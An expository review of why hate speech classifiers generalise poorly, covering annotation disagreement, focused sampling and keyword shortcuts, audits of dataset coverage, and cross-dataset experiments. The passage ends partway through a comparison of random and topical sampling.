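# Small and narrow training datasets as a cause of failure in hate speech classifiers

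## How hate speech classifiers are trained and scored

A hate speech classifier is a computer program that predicts whether a post is hate speech, meaning speech that attacks or promotes hatred of people because of a group identity such as religion, ethnicity or gender. Social media companies use classifiers because nobody can read hundreds of millions of posts a day. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) describes a common arrangement in which software filters posts and passes suspicious ones to human moderators. Researchers also use classifiers to measure how much hate speech circulates and whom it targets.

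Nearly all hate speech classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect posts and have people, called annotators, label them. They fit a model to most of this labelled dataset, test it on the rest, and then run it on unlabelled posts. Many classifiers do well on the test but much worse on posts from elsewhere. Researchers have blamed datasets with too few examples, datasets whose examples are too alike, and disagreement over what hate speech is. These explanations are hard to separate because one dataset can easily have all three problems.

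### Hate speech and offensive language

Offensive language is rude, insulting or profane language that does not attack people for a group identity. "The referee is a damn idiot" is offensive. "People of that faith ruin every street they move to" contains no rude words, but most definitions would count it as hate speech. "My gran called me a silly cow and I laughed all day" contains an insult but is neither offensive nor hate speech. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) gives similar examples from real tweets. One accuses immigrants of harming society without any direct insult, and another uses slurs in a personal account.

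Dataset builders have defined hate speech differently. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had annotators label tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and told them that the presence of a word, however offensive, does not make a tweet hateful. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) used a list of eleven criteria, the first of which was the use of a sexist or racial slur. A slur between friends could therefore count as hate in Waseem and Hovy's dataset but only as offensive in Davidson's.

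Annotators also struggle with the boundaries between labels. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) began with seven labels, including offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. At least ten people labeled each of 88 tweets that annotators had already judged inappropriate, and they disagreed about the label for most of them. The team then merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label, dropped cyberbullying, and kept hateful separate. With the resulting four labels, annotators agreed strongly on almost 70% of a 300-tweet sample.

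### Collecting and labelling posts

Random sampling, in which each post has the same chance of selection, represents a platform fairly but captures very little hate speech. Founta and colleagues put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the label, so a developer who labels 10,000 random tweets might find as few as ten examples of some kind of abuse. Most developers therefore use focused sampling, selecting posts by search word, topic or suspected author. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used both methods on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia to find personal attacks, a category that overlaps with hate speech. Attacks made up 0.9% of comments in their random sample, compared with 16.9% of comments made by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks.

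Labelling is slow and somewhat noisy. Wulczyn and colleagues hired crowd workers, made them pass a ten-question test, and collected at least ten judgements per comment. Agreement was still only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, but Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on the share of workers who judged a comment to be an attack worked better, even for predicting the majority's judgement.

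Five datasets come up again and again in this research:

- Waseem and Hovy's dataset holds 16,914 tweets, which they gathered over two months with a short list of search terms and labelled as racist, sexist or neither.
- Davidson and colleagues' dataset holds 24,802 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech, with the three labels above.
- Founta and colleagues' dataset holds 80,000 tweets, seven-eighths of them random and the rest chosen for negative sentiment and offensive words, with the labels abusive, hateful, normal and spam.
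- The Wikipedia comments come from a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions; the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 159,571 training and 63,978 test comments with labels for toxicity and for subtypes such as threats and identity attacks.
- HatEval holds 19,600 English and Spanish tweets about women and immigrants, which Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, prepared for SemEval, a series of language-processing contests.

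### Training a model

The oldest models in common use count words. Logistic regression, a typical one, gives each word a weight and computes the probability of hate as 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is a constant plus the sum of each word's weight times its count in the post. Training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities fit the labels. The same method can count short runs of characters instead of words, which works better with odd spellings. Waseem and Hovy got an F1 score (defined below) of 73.9 with characters and 64.6 with words.

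Recurrent networks process a post one word at a time and update an internal summary after each word, so word order matters. BERT-type models are first pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, such as books and Wikipedia. Developers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on labelled posts. Large language models can also classify posts through zero-shot prompting, in which a developer writes instructions but supplies no labelled examples.

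These models depend on the labelled dataset to very different degrees. A word-count model has no weight for a word that never occurred in training. A BERT-type model has already processed the word in pretraining, but it still learns what counts as hate from the labels. Zero-shot prompting uses no labelled training set, although developers still need labelled posts to measure how well it works.

### Scores

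Take an invented test set of 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful.

| | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not hateful | 30 | 870 | 900 |

If a test set contains 100 hateful posts and a classifier flags 90 posts, 60 of them hateful, its precision and recall can be calculated from those counts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, which is 60/90, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, which is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.63. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

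Accuracy here is 93%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a program that flags nothing would reach 90%. Macro-F1 guards against this by taking the plain average of the F1 for each class, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The F1 for the harmless posts is 0.96, which brings macro-F1 to 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the program that flags nothing.

Depending on how it is averaged, an overall F1 score can hide poor performance on a small class. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90, but for the hate class alone precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. Only about 5% of the tweets in their dataset were hateful, so the overall score depended mostly on the large offensive class.

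Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a post is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision covers all thresholds by measuring the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It is calculated by ranking posts from highest score to lowest and taking the mean of the precision at each hateful post. If five posts are ranked hateful, harmless, hateful, harmless, harmless, the precisions at the two hateful posts are 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is 0.83. Random scoring gives a value about equal to prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful. An average precision of 0.30 is therefore no better than random scoring where 30% of posts are hateful, but far better where 1% are.

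Precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. The classifier in the table flags 60% of hateful posts and 3.3% of harmless ones. On 10,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, the same rates produce 60 correct flags and 330 false alarms, and precision falls from 0.67 to 0.15. A test set therefore overstates precision if hateful posts are more common in it than in the posts the classifier will handle in use. About 10% of the tweets that Basile and colleagues first annotated were hateful, but they raised the share to about 42% in the data they released.

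### What a random test split cannot reveal

In the standard design, the test posts are a random part of the dataset. Wulczyn and colleagues randomly split their comments 3:1:1 into training, tuning and test sets. Waseem and Hovy used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, tested on each part after training on the other nine, and averaged the results.

If the posts in a dataset are all drawn from the same distribution, a classifier's error on a random held-out part of the dataset is a fair estimate of its error on new posts from that distribution. But the classifier will be used on posts from a different distribution, and no random split of the dataset can measure how much the two differ. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in their survey *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, say the usual test assumes that the two distributions are the same, and conclude from results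 on other datasets that they are not.

Waseem and Hovy, for example, collected tweets partly by searching for the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, which attracted sexist tweets about the contestants. A classifier that associates the hashtag with sexism will do well on the held-out tweets, because the hashtag appears there with the same mix of labels. All 1,972 racist tweets in the dataset came from nine accounts, so a random split will almost certainly put tweets from the same people in both the training and test sets.

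Near-duplicates have a similar effect. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making harder splits, illustrates this with a toy dataset of points in two crescents. The same type of model reached 98% accuracy on a random split but 59% to 91% on five splits that kept the training and test points apart.

Newly collected data provides better evidence for language tasks. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compares scores on random splits with scores on new samples from the same domain. In one task, a BERT model reduced error by 80% relative to a random baseline on the random split, but by only 45% on the new samples. The ranking of systems could also change. A word tagger without its final layer did worse than the full tagger on the random split but better on new text.

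A deliberately harder split only partly fixes this. In that same work, splits designed to make training and test data as different as possible still overestimated performance on four of seven tasks. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) tested such splits in 19 languages, on the task of cutting words into their meaningful parts, and found that they gave scores well below those on new random samples. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of new data. A hard split underestimates performance on new posts that resemble the old ones, but may still overestimate it on posts from somewhere else. *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance* (2022) adds that no model could do a decent job without some similarity between training and test data. A hard split is therefore a useful warning, but it can't replace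 testing on posts from outside the dataset.

*CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019), which describes one team's entry to the HatEval hate speech contest, reports an F1 of about 81% on the training dataset and 36% on the official test. Memorisation may explain some of that gap. But Basile and colleagues had also taken most of the training tweets about women from earlier contests, so the training and test sets were not simply random splits of one collection. English entries averaged a macro-F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for a program that labels every tweet harmless. Spanish entries averaged 0.68, which suggests that the particular English data contributed to the low scores as much as the contest's design did.

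### Sparse data, narrow data and brittle classifiers

Schmidt and Wiegand (2017), in *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing*, named data sparsity as a problem because a word-count model can use only words that occur in both the training and test posts, and posts are short. If the training posts call a group "vermin" and a new post calls it "an infestation", the weight on "vermin" doesn't help. Vidgen and Derczynski later described the problem more broadly, as datasets that are small and lack linguistic variety. In this sense, data is sparse when there are too few labelled examples, or too little linguistic variety among them, to learn a pattern reliably.

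A narrow dataset, whatever its size, contains posts from only a few topics, targets, authors, platforms, places or periods. Schmidt and Wiegand noted that searching for topics likely to attract hate raises the share of hateful posts but limits the dataset to those topics and to certain kinds of hate. A brittle classifier scores well on data like its training data but much worse when the input changes.

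A dataset's size doesn't determine its variety. A hundred thousand tweets about one television show are less varied than two thousand posts from twenty forums over ten years. Real datasets are usually varied in some ways and narrow in others. Founta and colleagues' 80,000 tweets are mostly a random sample, which should bring in many topics, but they are all in English and all date from eleven days in 2017. A large dataset can also contain few hateful posts. In a random subsample of 10,000 of those tweets, about 4% of the judgements were abusive or hateful.

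A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much repetition reduces the information in a sample. If a sample of n items consists of equal groups of m related items, and the correlation within a group is r, the sample is about as informative as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent items. Two thousand posts split evenly among ten authors, with a modest r of 0.1, are then equivalent to about 96 independent posts. The formula applies to estimating an average and is not a law for classifiers, but it explains why another thousand posts from the same ten people may add so little.

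A classifier can also look brittle because the test data was labelled by different criteria from the training data. A classifier that had learned Waseem and Hovy's criteria perfectly would still lose points on tweets with Davidson and colleagues' labels, because it would flag slurs that their annotators counted as merely offensive. To separate this cause from the size and variety of the training data, researchers have to change one of the three and keep the others constant. In 2017 Schmidt and Wiegand knew of no study that had examined how the amount of labelled data, the simplest of these causes, affects hate speech classifiers.

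## What audits of labelled datasets found

Several research teams have surveyed the available datasets and recorded their languages, platforms, sizes, labels and targets. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets for detecting online abuse, which includes hate speech, harassment and profanity. In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) covered 492 datasets and focused on the groups under attack. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) limited their review to 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and worked out where many of the posts came from. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined how researchers had built 135 datasets.

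| Audit | Covers datasets up to | Datasets | In English | With Twitter posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and Derczynski | early 2020 | 63 | 25 (40%) | 39 (62%) |
| Yu and colleagues | March 2022 | 492 | 298 (61%) | 272 (55%) |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 2023 | 75 | 29 (39%) | 48 (64%) |
| Wang and colleagues | early 2025 | 135 | 55 (41%) | 70 (52%) |

The percentages cannot be read as a trend over time, because the teams included different datasets. Yu and colleagues included unreleased datasets but read only papers in English. Vidgen and Derczynski kept only datasets available to other researchers. Tonneau and colleagues covered only eight languages. The audits also overlap, because Tonneau's and Wang's teams both began their searches with an online catalogue of datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski set up. Still, all four teams found that English was the most common language and Twitter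 the most common source.

### Size, share of abuse and context

The datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review ranged from 469 posts to 17 million. The largest usually came from agreements with platforms, while carefully hand-labelled datasets tended to be small. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the datasets with millions of entries use the host platform's moderation decisions as labels. Moderators also remove spam and sexual content, so a developer who chooses one of these datasets for its size may get vaguer labels.

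On average, 36.7% of the posts in a dataset were abusive (unweighted by dataset size), and four datasets contained only abuse. Vidgen and Derczynski estimate that the real prevalence of abuse is probably less than 1%, depending on the community. The gap comes mostly from focused sampling, which targets posts likely to be abusive. One team that didn't use it collected posts from two video game forums, and about 1% were abusive. Because most of the datasets contain a larger share of abuse than real communities do, testing a classifier on them will overstate its precision.

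Annotators mostly worked without context. In 62 of the 63 datasets they labelled single posts, and in the remaining one they labelled users. Only three datasets appear to have come from projects that showed annotators the whole conversation. The reply "Send them all back" is hateful under a post about refugees but harmless under one about faulty headphones, and an annotator who sees only the reply has to guess. Collecting more posts would not remove the resulting label errors.

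The datasets were also poorly documented. Vidgen and Derczynski found no information about the annotators for 27 datasets, very little for 24, and a detailed description for only 12. The creators of 27 datasets had not published their labelling guidelines, and the creators of another 20 had given only a brief summary. Without full guidelines, it is hard to tell whether two datasets differ in their posts or in their labelling rules. Documentation had not improved much by 2025. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 78 had no annotator demographics and 23 had no definition of what the annotators were supposed to find.

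### Which groups the datasets cover

Yu and colleagues started with 2,533 papers and kept the 341 that introduced a new dataset. For 314 of the 492 datasets (64%), the creators had named at least one target in their definition or had done something to find or label posts about it. The other 178 dealt with hateful content in general. The most common targets were:

- race, in 188 datasets
- gender, in 172
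- religion, in 158
- sexuality, in 110
- political affiliation, in 92

Few datasets covered age, body image, social class or disability. Race was the most frequent target in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones. A researcher who trains a classifier on Arabic data and tests it on French data may therefore be changing the target as well as the language, and can't tell from a low score which change caused it.

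A dataset's definition of hate speech is a poor guide to its contents, so Yu and colleagues compared the targets listed in the creators' definition ("conceptualized"), the targets the creators searched for, labelled or analysed ("operationalized"), and the targets found in the posts themselves ("detected"). In their example, a researcher defines hate as attacks based on race, gender or religion but collects data with only gender in mind, and the finished dataset also contains attacks on people's politics.

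The full comparison covered 15 widely cited English datasets and checked whether the creators had searched for or labelled the same targets they listed in their definition. The targets matched exactly in only three datasets. In seven, the creators had listed targets in the definition but asked annotators only whether a post was hateful. Two teams had labelled more targets than they defined. One of these set out to study hostility to immigrants, noticed how many of the posts were about politicians, and added politicians as a target. The last three datasets covered general abuse or toxicity and had no stated targets.

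Yu and colleagues detected targets by matching the hateful posts against a dictionary of identity terms in eleven categories. In datasets whose creators had planned for particular targets, any single unplanned category made up between 1% and 16% of the posts. The 16% figure appears only once in the results, for political terms in a collection of comments from the Fox News website. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the posts with a detected target, but their percentages add up to 100% only if posts with no detected target are included, so it seems to be a share of all the hateful posts.

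The team checked 33 of the dictionary's matches by hand and found 21 correct, which is 64% (the paper gives 68%). They did not measure how many targets the dictionary missed, but it probably missed many, since 35% of hateful posts matched no term. That share was 76% for Founta and colleagues' tweets and 5% for Davidson and colleagues'. Davidson's team had collected tweets using terms from the Hatebase lexicon, and Yu's dictionary grew out of a Hatebase list, so the 5% may reflect shared vocabulary more than clearer targets. The dictionary would also miss most implicit hate. It is good enough to show that unplanned targets exist, but I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

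In the 15 datasets, targets named in the creators' definitions tended to be well represented in the posts if the creators had also labelled or searched for them. Targets that appeared only in the definition were often rare or missing.

A dataset that labels which group each post targets can still cover those groups very unevenly. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a widely used English dataset of about 20,000 posts, the three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of labelled instances and the ten least frequent for 2.7% combined. Davidson and colleagues' dataset has no target labels, so making the same count would require labelling its tweets again.

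Even when many datasets cover the same target, they may define it differently. *Resources for Automated Identification of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found 63 resources that covered sexism, misogyny or related abuse. The creators of 28 called their subject sexism and 16 called it misogyny, while the other 19 resources treated gender-based abuse as one category of a wider problem. Some creators offered little more than "hate against women" as a definition. Others drew on psychology to separate hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, which can look like a compliment. Merging all 63 would give a developer many examples but very inconsistent labels.

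### Where the posts come from

Counting languages hides differences between countries that share one. For instance, an abbreviation for "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan is a racial slur in Britain. Tonneau and colleagues therefore tried to find out where people who posted tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish lived. They obtained tweet identifiers for 19 datasets, retrieved each tweet's coordinates or the location in its author's profile, and converted these to countries. They then compared the countries with the locations of Facebook and Instagram users, and of all speakers of each language.

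Most of the English-language authors were in the United States and the United Kingdom, most of the Arabic ones in Jordan, and most of the Spanish ones in Chile and Spain. India, Nigeria and Pakistan had far fewer authors in the English data than expected from their numbers of English speakers. The same was true of Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in the Arabic data, and of Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in the Spanish data.

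The causes of the imbalance between countries seem to differ by language. For English, the correlation between countries' shares of the datasets and their shares of Twitter users was 0.99, so much of the imbalance probably reflects where Twitter's users are. For Arabic, the correlation was only 0.21. Jordan dominates the Arabic data because the tweets in the largest dataset were deliberately collected from Jordanian cities. That dataset has 403,688 tweets, or 84% of the 478,326 Arabic posts in the audit.

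The evidence for the English result is rather limited. Tonneau and colleagues could assign a country to 50,116 English tweets, only 8% of the posts in the English datasets they surveyed, compared with 52% for Arabic and 27% for Spanish. Some tweets had disappeared, and many users had given no usable location. People in some countries may also be more willing to say where they live, which would distort the comparison and be hard to correct for.

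The team also checked whether annotators came from the same places as the posts. Creators of about two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets reported both origins, which matched at least partly. Creators of the English datasets never reported both. Founta and colleagues did report where the annotators of their English tweets lived, and the largest group, 48%, was in Venezuela.

### How coverage has changed

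Datasets have become much more varied since 2017. Yu and colleagues found that researchers in nine countries had contributed datasets before that year, and researchers in 59 countries had done so by 2022. Almost all the early datasets were in English, but after 2018, languages outside the five most common had nearly as many new datasets each year as English did. Creators also began to cover more targets in each dataset, and more creators combined posts from several platforms. Vidgen and Derczynski found no Russian datasets in 2020. Yu and colleagues counted 25 up to March 2022, but they used looser criteria, which must explain part of the difference.

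Researchers disagree about whether English is becoming less dominant among hate speech datasets. Tonneau and colleagues reported that its share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023, while Wang and colleagues saw no decline. Their search methods probably explain some of the difference. Tonneau's team ran a separate web search for each of their eight languages, while Wang's used one set of English keywords. Wang's audit included two Turkish datasets to Tonneau's six, and seven Arabic datasets (including Levantine Arabic) to Tonneau's twelve, even though Wang's team accepted a wider range of abusive content. Wang's team therefore very likely missed datasets in languages other than English.

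That makes some decline in the English share believable, but the drop from 100% in 2016 is less dramatic than it sounds, because there were very few datasets that year. The 2023 figure of 39% is also the English share of all 75 datasets, so it appears to be a running total rather than the share for datasets published that year.

Recently added datasets have mostly been small. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, describes new datasets in Assamese and Bodo, two languages of northeast India, and a collection of 3,000 tweets in four languages, 608 of them in Persian. Persian was another of the gaps in 2020. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) mentions the first open labelled dataset of tweets that mix Wolof with other languages, which contains 3,510 tweets. *Comparison of Modern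 Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) uses a new Lithuanian dataset with five categories of target. The English collection in the same study, which merges many older datasets, has 360,493 comments.

Some dataset creators now choose which targets of hate to cover based on the country. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) presents a Turkish dataset that covers refugees, religious sects, occupations and rival cities, as well as more common targets such as women and ethnic groups. A list translated from English would probably not have included the sects or the cities.

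Most languages still have few labelled datasets. Ng (2026) writes in *SEAHateCheck* that resources exist mainly for languages such as English and Chinese, so developers in Southeast Asia have little to work with. Twelve of the languages and dialects in Wang and colleagues' audit had one dataset each. A first dataset helps, but a classifier trained on it will depend on one team's search terms, platform and definition of hate speech.

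The posts are also getting old. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (October 2026), a comparison of 14 languages, uses public datasets whose posts date from roughly 2016 to 2023, most of them from Twitter. To compare the languages fairly, the researchers cut the larger datasets to the size of the smallest adequate one, which had about 4,500 hateful posts.

### From counts to effects

Most audits rely on what creators wrote about their datasets. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, objected that such surveys are superficial, and published software for examining the posts directly. The software plots when the posts were written, ranks authors by how many they contributed, and lists the words most strongly associated with each label. It could show, for example, that a dataset of 20,000 posts comes from three weeks or a handful of accounts,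 which a table of sizes and languages would not.

Auditors need dates and author names to check whether a dataset is narrow, but many datasets no longer have them. When creators release only tweet identifiers, this information is available only while the tweets stay online. One dataset lost more than 60% of its content within about a year, and platforms are especially likely to remove hateful posts. Creators who release the text avoid this loss but often remove the dates, names and other details that would show the dataset is narrow. An audit based on the original paper may therefore describe data that nobody can now download.

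Even a complete count of what the datasets contain would not measure how a gap affects a classifier. Disability is rare in the datasets, but a classifier could still recognise hate against disabled people if it is worded like attacks on other groups. Gender was the second most common target in Yu and colleagues' count, yet Abercrombie and colleagues report that systems do worse on sexist and misogynistic abuse. Measuring the effect takes an experiment. Wich and colleagues propose drawing the same number of posts from every dataset, training a separate classifier on each sample, and testing every classifier on all the datasets. Because the samples are the same size, differences between the classifiers' scores cannot come from the number of training posts, but they may come from either the content of the posts or the labels.

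## How search words, topics and a few authors become shortcuts

Datasets are narrow mainly because finding hateful posts takes a lot of labelling. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that an average of 0.7% of tweets in random samples from one day were hateful. At that rate, a team that wants 1,000 hateful posts has to label about 143,000 random ones (1,000 / 0.007), which takes almost 1,200 hours of work if three people each spend ten seconds on every post. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for a few terms instead. About a third of the tweets they labelled were racist or sexist, so they needed only about 3,000 labelled tweets for every 1,000 hateful ones.

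Researchers do focused sampling in two main ways. Some start with a random sample and add posts that are likely to be abusive, which Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, call boosted random sampling. The Founta and Wikipedia comment datasets were both built this way. Others, like Waseem and Hovy, collect only posts that match chosen words or topics. Both methods create shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what makes a post hateful. A classifier may learn these shortcuts instead of learning to recognize hate.

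### How selection changes what a word predicts

Let p(x, y) be the probability that a post on the platform has text x and label y, and let s(x) be the chance that collectors pick up a post with text x. The posts they end up with follow the distribution

q(x, y) = p(x, y) s(x) / E[s]

where E[s], the average of s(x) over all posts, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a plain keyword search, s(x) is 1 if the text contains a search word and 0 if it doesn't.

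Dividing q(x, y) by q(x) gives q(y | x), the probability of each label for a particular text. The terms s(x) and E[s] cancel, so q(y | x) = p(y | x) wherever s(x) is above zero. A post found by the search is therefore exactly as likely to be hateful as the same text elsewhere on the platform, and searching by text would not harm a model that had the right answer for every complete text.

For a single word, however, selection can change the share of posts that are hateful, because it changes which posts containing that word are counted. Suppose 10,000 posts mention football and 100 of them, or 1%, are hateful. Collectors search for a phrase popular with sexist users, which occurs in 80 of the hateful football posts and 120 of the harmless ones. They get 200 football posts, 40% of them hateful. Even if every label is correct, "football" now looks like a sign of hate. The other 9,800 football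 posts have s(x) = 0, so the dataset contains no information about them.

Almost every sentence in a dataset occurs only once, so a model trained on a few thousand examples has to generalise from words and short phrases. This makes it harder to learn that "football" is irrelevant given the rest of the sentence. Sparse data and narrow data make each other's effects worse, because a model with few examples relies more on single words, and focused sampling makes those words misleading.

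The cancellation fails if selection depends on something other than the text. A slur may be friendly from one author and hateful from another, so collectors who choose posts by author can change how often the same text is hateful. Choosing posts by label has a similar effect, and Basile and colleagues did something like this when they raised the share of hateful tweets in HatEval after annotation.

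To look for shortcuts, researchers often rank words by pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ] = log₂ [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 0 means that the word carries no information about the label, and a PMI of 1 means that it doubles the label's probability. Wiegand and colleagues report that in one small English dataset, 14.3% of posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" occur in abusive posts. The PMI is log₂(0.80 / 0.143), or about 2.5, so abuse is more than five times as likely when the word appears. "CBS" and "Hollywood" also strongly predicted abuse in that dataset, because many of the posts repeated the claim that Jews control the American media.

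PMI is unreliable for rare words because any word that occurs only in abusive posts gets the highest possible value, even if it occurs once. *Competency Problems* (2021), a paper on such patterns in language datasets, notes that earlier researchers handled this with arbitrary frequency cut-offs. It proposes a statistical test that accounts for both a word's frequency and its correlation with the label. In the small dataset above, a word that occurs once has a 14% chance of landing in an abusive post by luck, but about 200 abusive posts out of 256 is far too many to be chance.

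### Football tweets and false alarms

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets. They reduced each dataset's labels to "abusive" and "not abusive", then trained the same type of simple word-based classifier on each dataset separately. They tested each classifier on held-out posts from its own dataset and on the other five datasets, and scored it by macro-F1.

| Dataset | Posts | Sampling | Score on its own held-out posts | Scores on the other five datasets |
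|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 312,737 | boosted random | 88.2 | 60–86 |
| Founta and colleagues | 59,357 | boosted random | 87.3 | 61–85 |
| Messages from mixed sources | 1,525 | boosted random | 83.3 | 60–73 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,165 | by topic | 80.5 | 53–62 |
| Web posts from mixed sources | 3,438 | by topic | 71.8 | 49–62 |
| Facebook posts | 15,000 | by topic | 70.4 | 56–69 |

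The score of 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets was suspiciously high. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in that dataset contained a word from a list of abusive terms, compared with 76% in Founta and colleagues' dataset. Abuse without abusive words should be harder to detect, and scores were lower on the two other datasets collected by topic.

The words with the highest PMI suggested an explanation. In Founta and colleagues' tweets, the top ten were all insults, swear words or slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the collectors had gathered many tweets about whether women should commentate on football. Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier on 500 new random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% as abusive, but when the researchers checked by hand, at most 5% were. Even if the classifier caught every abusive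 tweet, its precision on this sample was at most about 7%.

They also removed 25 topic words that seemed to have nothing to do with abuse, and when they retrained and tested the classifier, its score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing instead the 17 words that Waseem and Hovy had used as search terms lowered the score from 80.5 to 76.3. Some of those search terms had become shortcuts. A hashtag for women who oppose feminism was associated with abuse, while "gamergate", a harassment campaign in the video game world, was associated with harmless tweets.

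These drops are rather modest considering how badly the classifier did on football tweets, probably partly because other shortcuts remained. The 25 words came from the 100 with the highest PMI, a cut-off that Wiegand and colleagues call arbitrary. Removing words also doesn't stop the classifier from relying on an author's recognisable style.

The results on other datasets look worse. After training on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the classifier scored 61 on the Wikipedia comments, where a program that flags nothing would score about 47. After training on 1,525 messages from mixed sources, it scored 72. Training on a tenth as many posts produced a better classifier, so a shortage of examples can't be the main problem with Waseem and Hovy's data.

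But different definitions may explain part of the gap. A personal insult that attacks no group counts as abusive in the Wikipedia comments but as harmless in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and merging the labels doesn't remove that difference. The 1,525 messages also resemble the Wikipedia comments because both contain many openly abusive words. The 500 football tweets are better evidence because they came from the same platform as the training data and hardly any were abusive by any definition. But Wiegand and colleagues picked topic words they expected to cause trouble, so 70% is a worst case, not the classifier's general rate of false alarms.

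### Search words in almost every post

Searching for tweets by slur can produce a dataset in which almost every tweet contains a slur or swear word. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted these words in three datasets. They found at least one in 99% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets, which were collected by searching with the Hatebase lexicon, and in 32% of Founta and colleagues'. In AbuseEval, a set of 14,100 tweets collected with milder search terms such as "you are" and "gun control", 15% contained one.

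Slurs and other bad words help little in separating hateful posts from harmless ones when nearly every post contains them, as in Davidson and colleagues' dataset. A simple rule marks a tweet as offensive or hateful if it contains a listed word, and as harmless otherwise. By Yin and Zubiaga's counts, this rule is right about 84% of the time on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, but marking every tweet as offensive or hateful is right about 83% of the time. On Founta and colleagues' tweets, the rule is right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for marking every tweet as harmless. A model trained on Founta and colleagues' data therefore gains much more from spotting bad words than one trained on Davidson and colleagues' data.

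Yin and Zubiaga trained and tested BERT models on each dataset, and the results fit this. The models often flagged harmless tweets that contained a listed word, most often on Founta and colleagues' data and least often on Davidson and colleagues'. Boosted random sampling avoids the football problem but can cause these false positives, because most of the harmless posts come from the random part of the sample and contain no listed words.

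Labelling, as well as sampling, may lead classifiers to rely on particular words. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators not to judge a tweet by its words alone, while Founta and colleagues gave theirs much less guidance. Yin and Zubiaga found a friendly use of a reclaimed slur labelled hateful in Founta and colleagues' dataset, and a similar tweet labelled offensive in Davidson and colleagues'. Swearing is part of what "offensive" means, so swear words are partly valid evidence of offensive language, but relying on such words is a bigger problem when detecting hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes evidence that models similar to BERT still give too much weight to words associated with hate, even where those words don't determine whether a text is hateful.

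Searching with slurs also tends to miss hate without slurs. Only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset contain no word from Yin and Zubiaga's list. That list includes the Hatebase terms used to find the tweets, so the low figure is partly a result of the search method. The formula still predicts a low figure, because s(x) is zero or close to it for hate without slurs.

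### Varying the sampling within one source

The datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared differ in many ways besides sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020) tried to isolate the effect of sampling in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They drew random and topical samples of 20,000 posts from the Wikipedia comments and from 1.8 million comments on Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. For the topical samples, they kept only comments that contained words such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". They trained a word-based classifier on most of each sample, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over three samples of each kind.

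| Source | Sample | Abusive | F1 for abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
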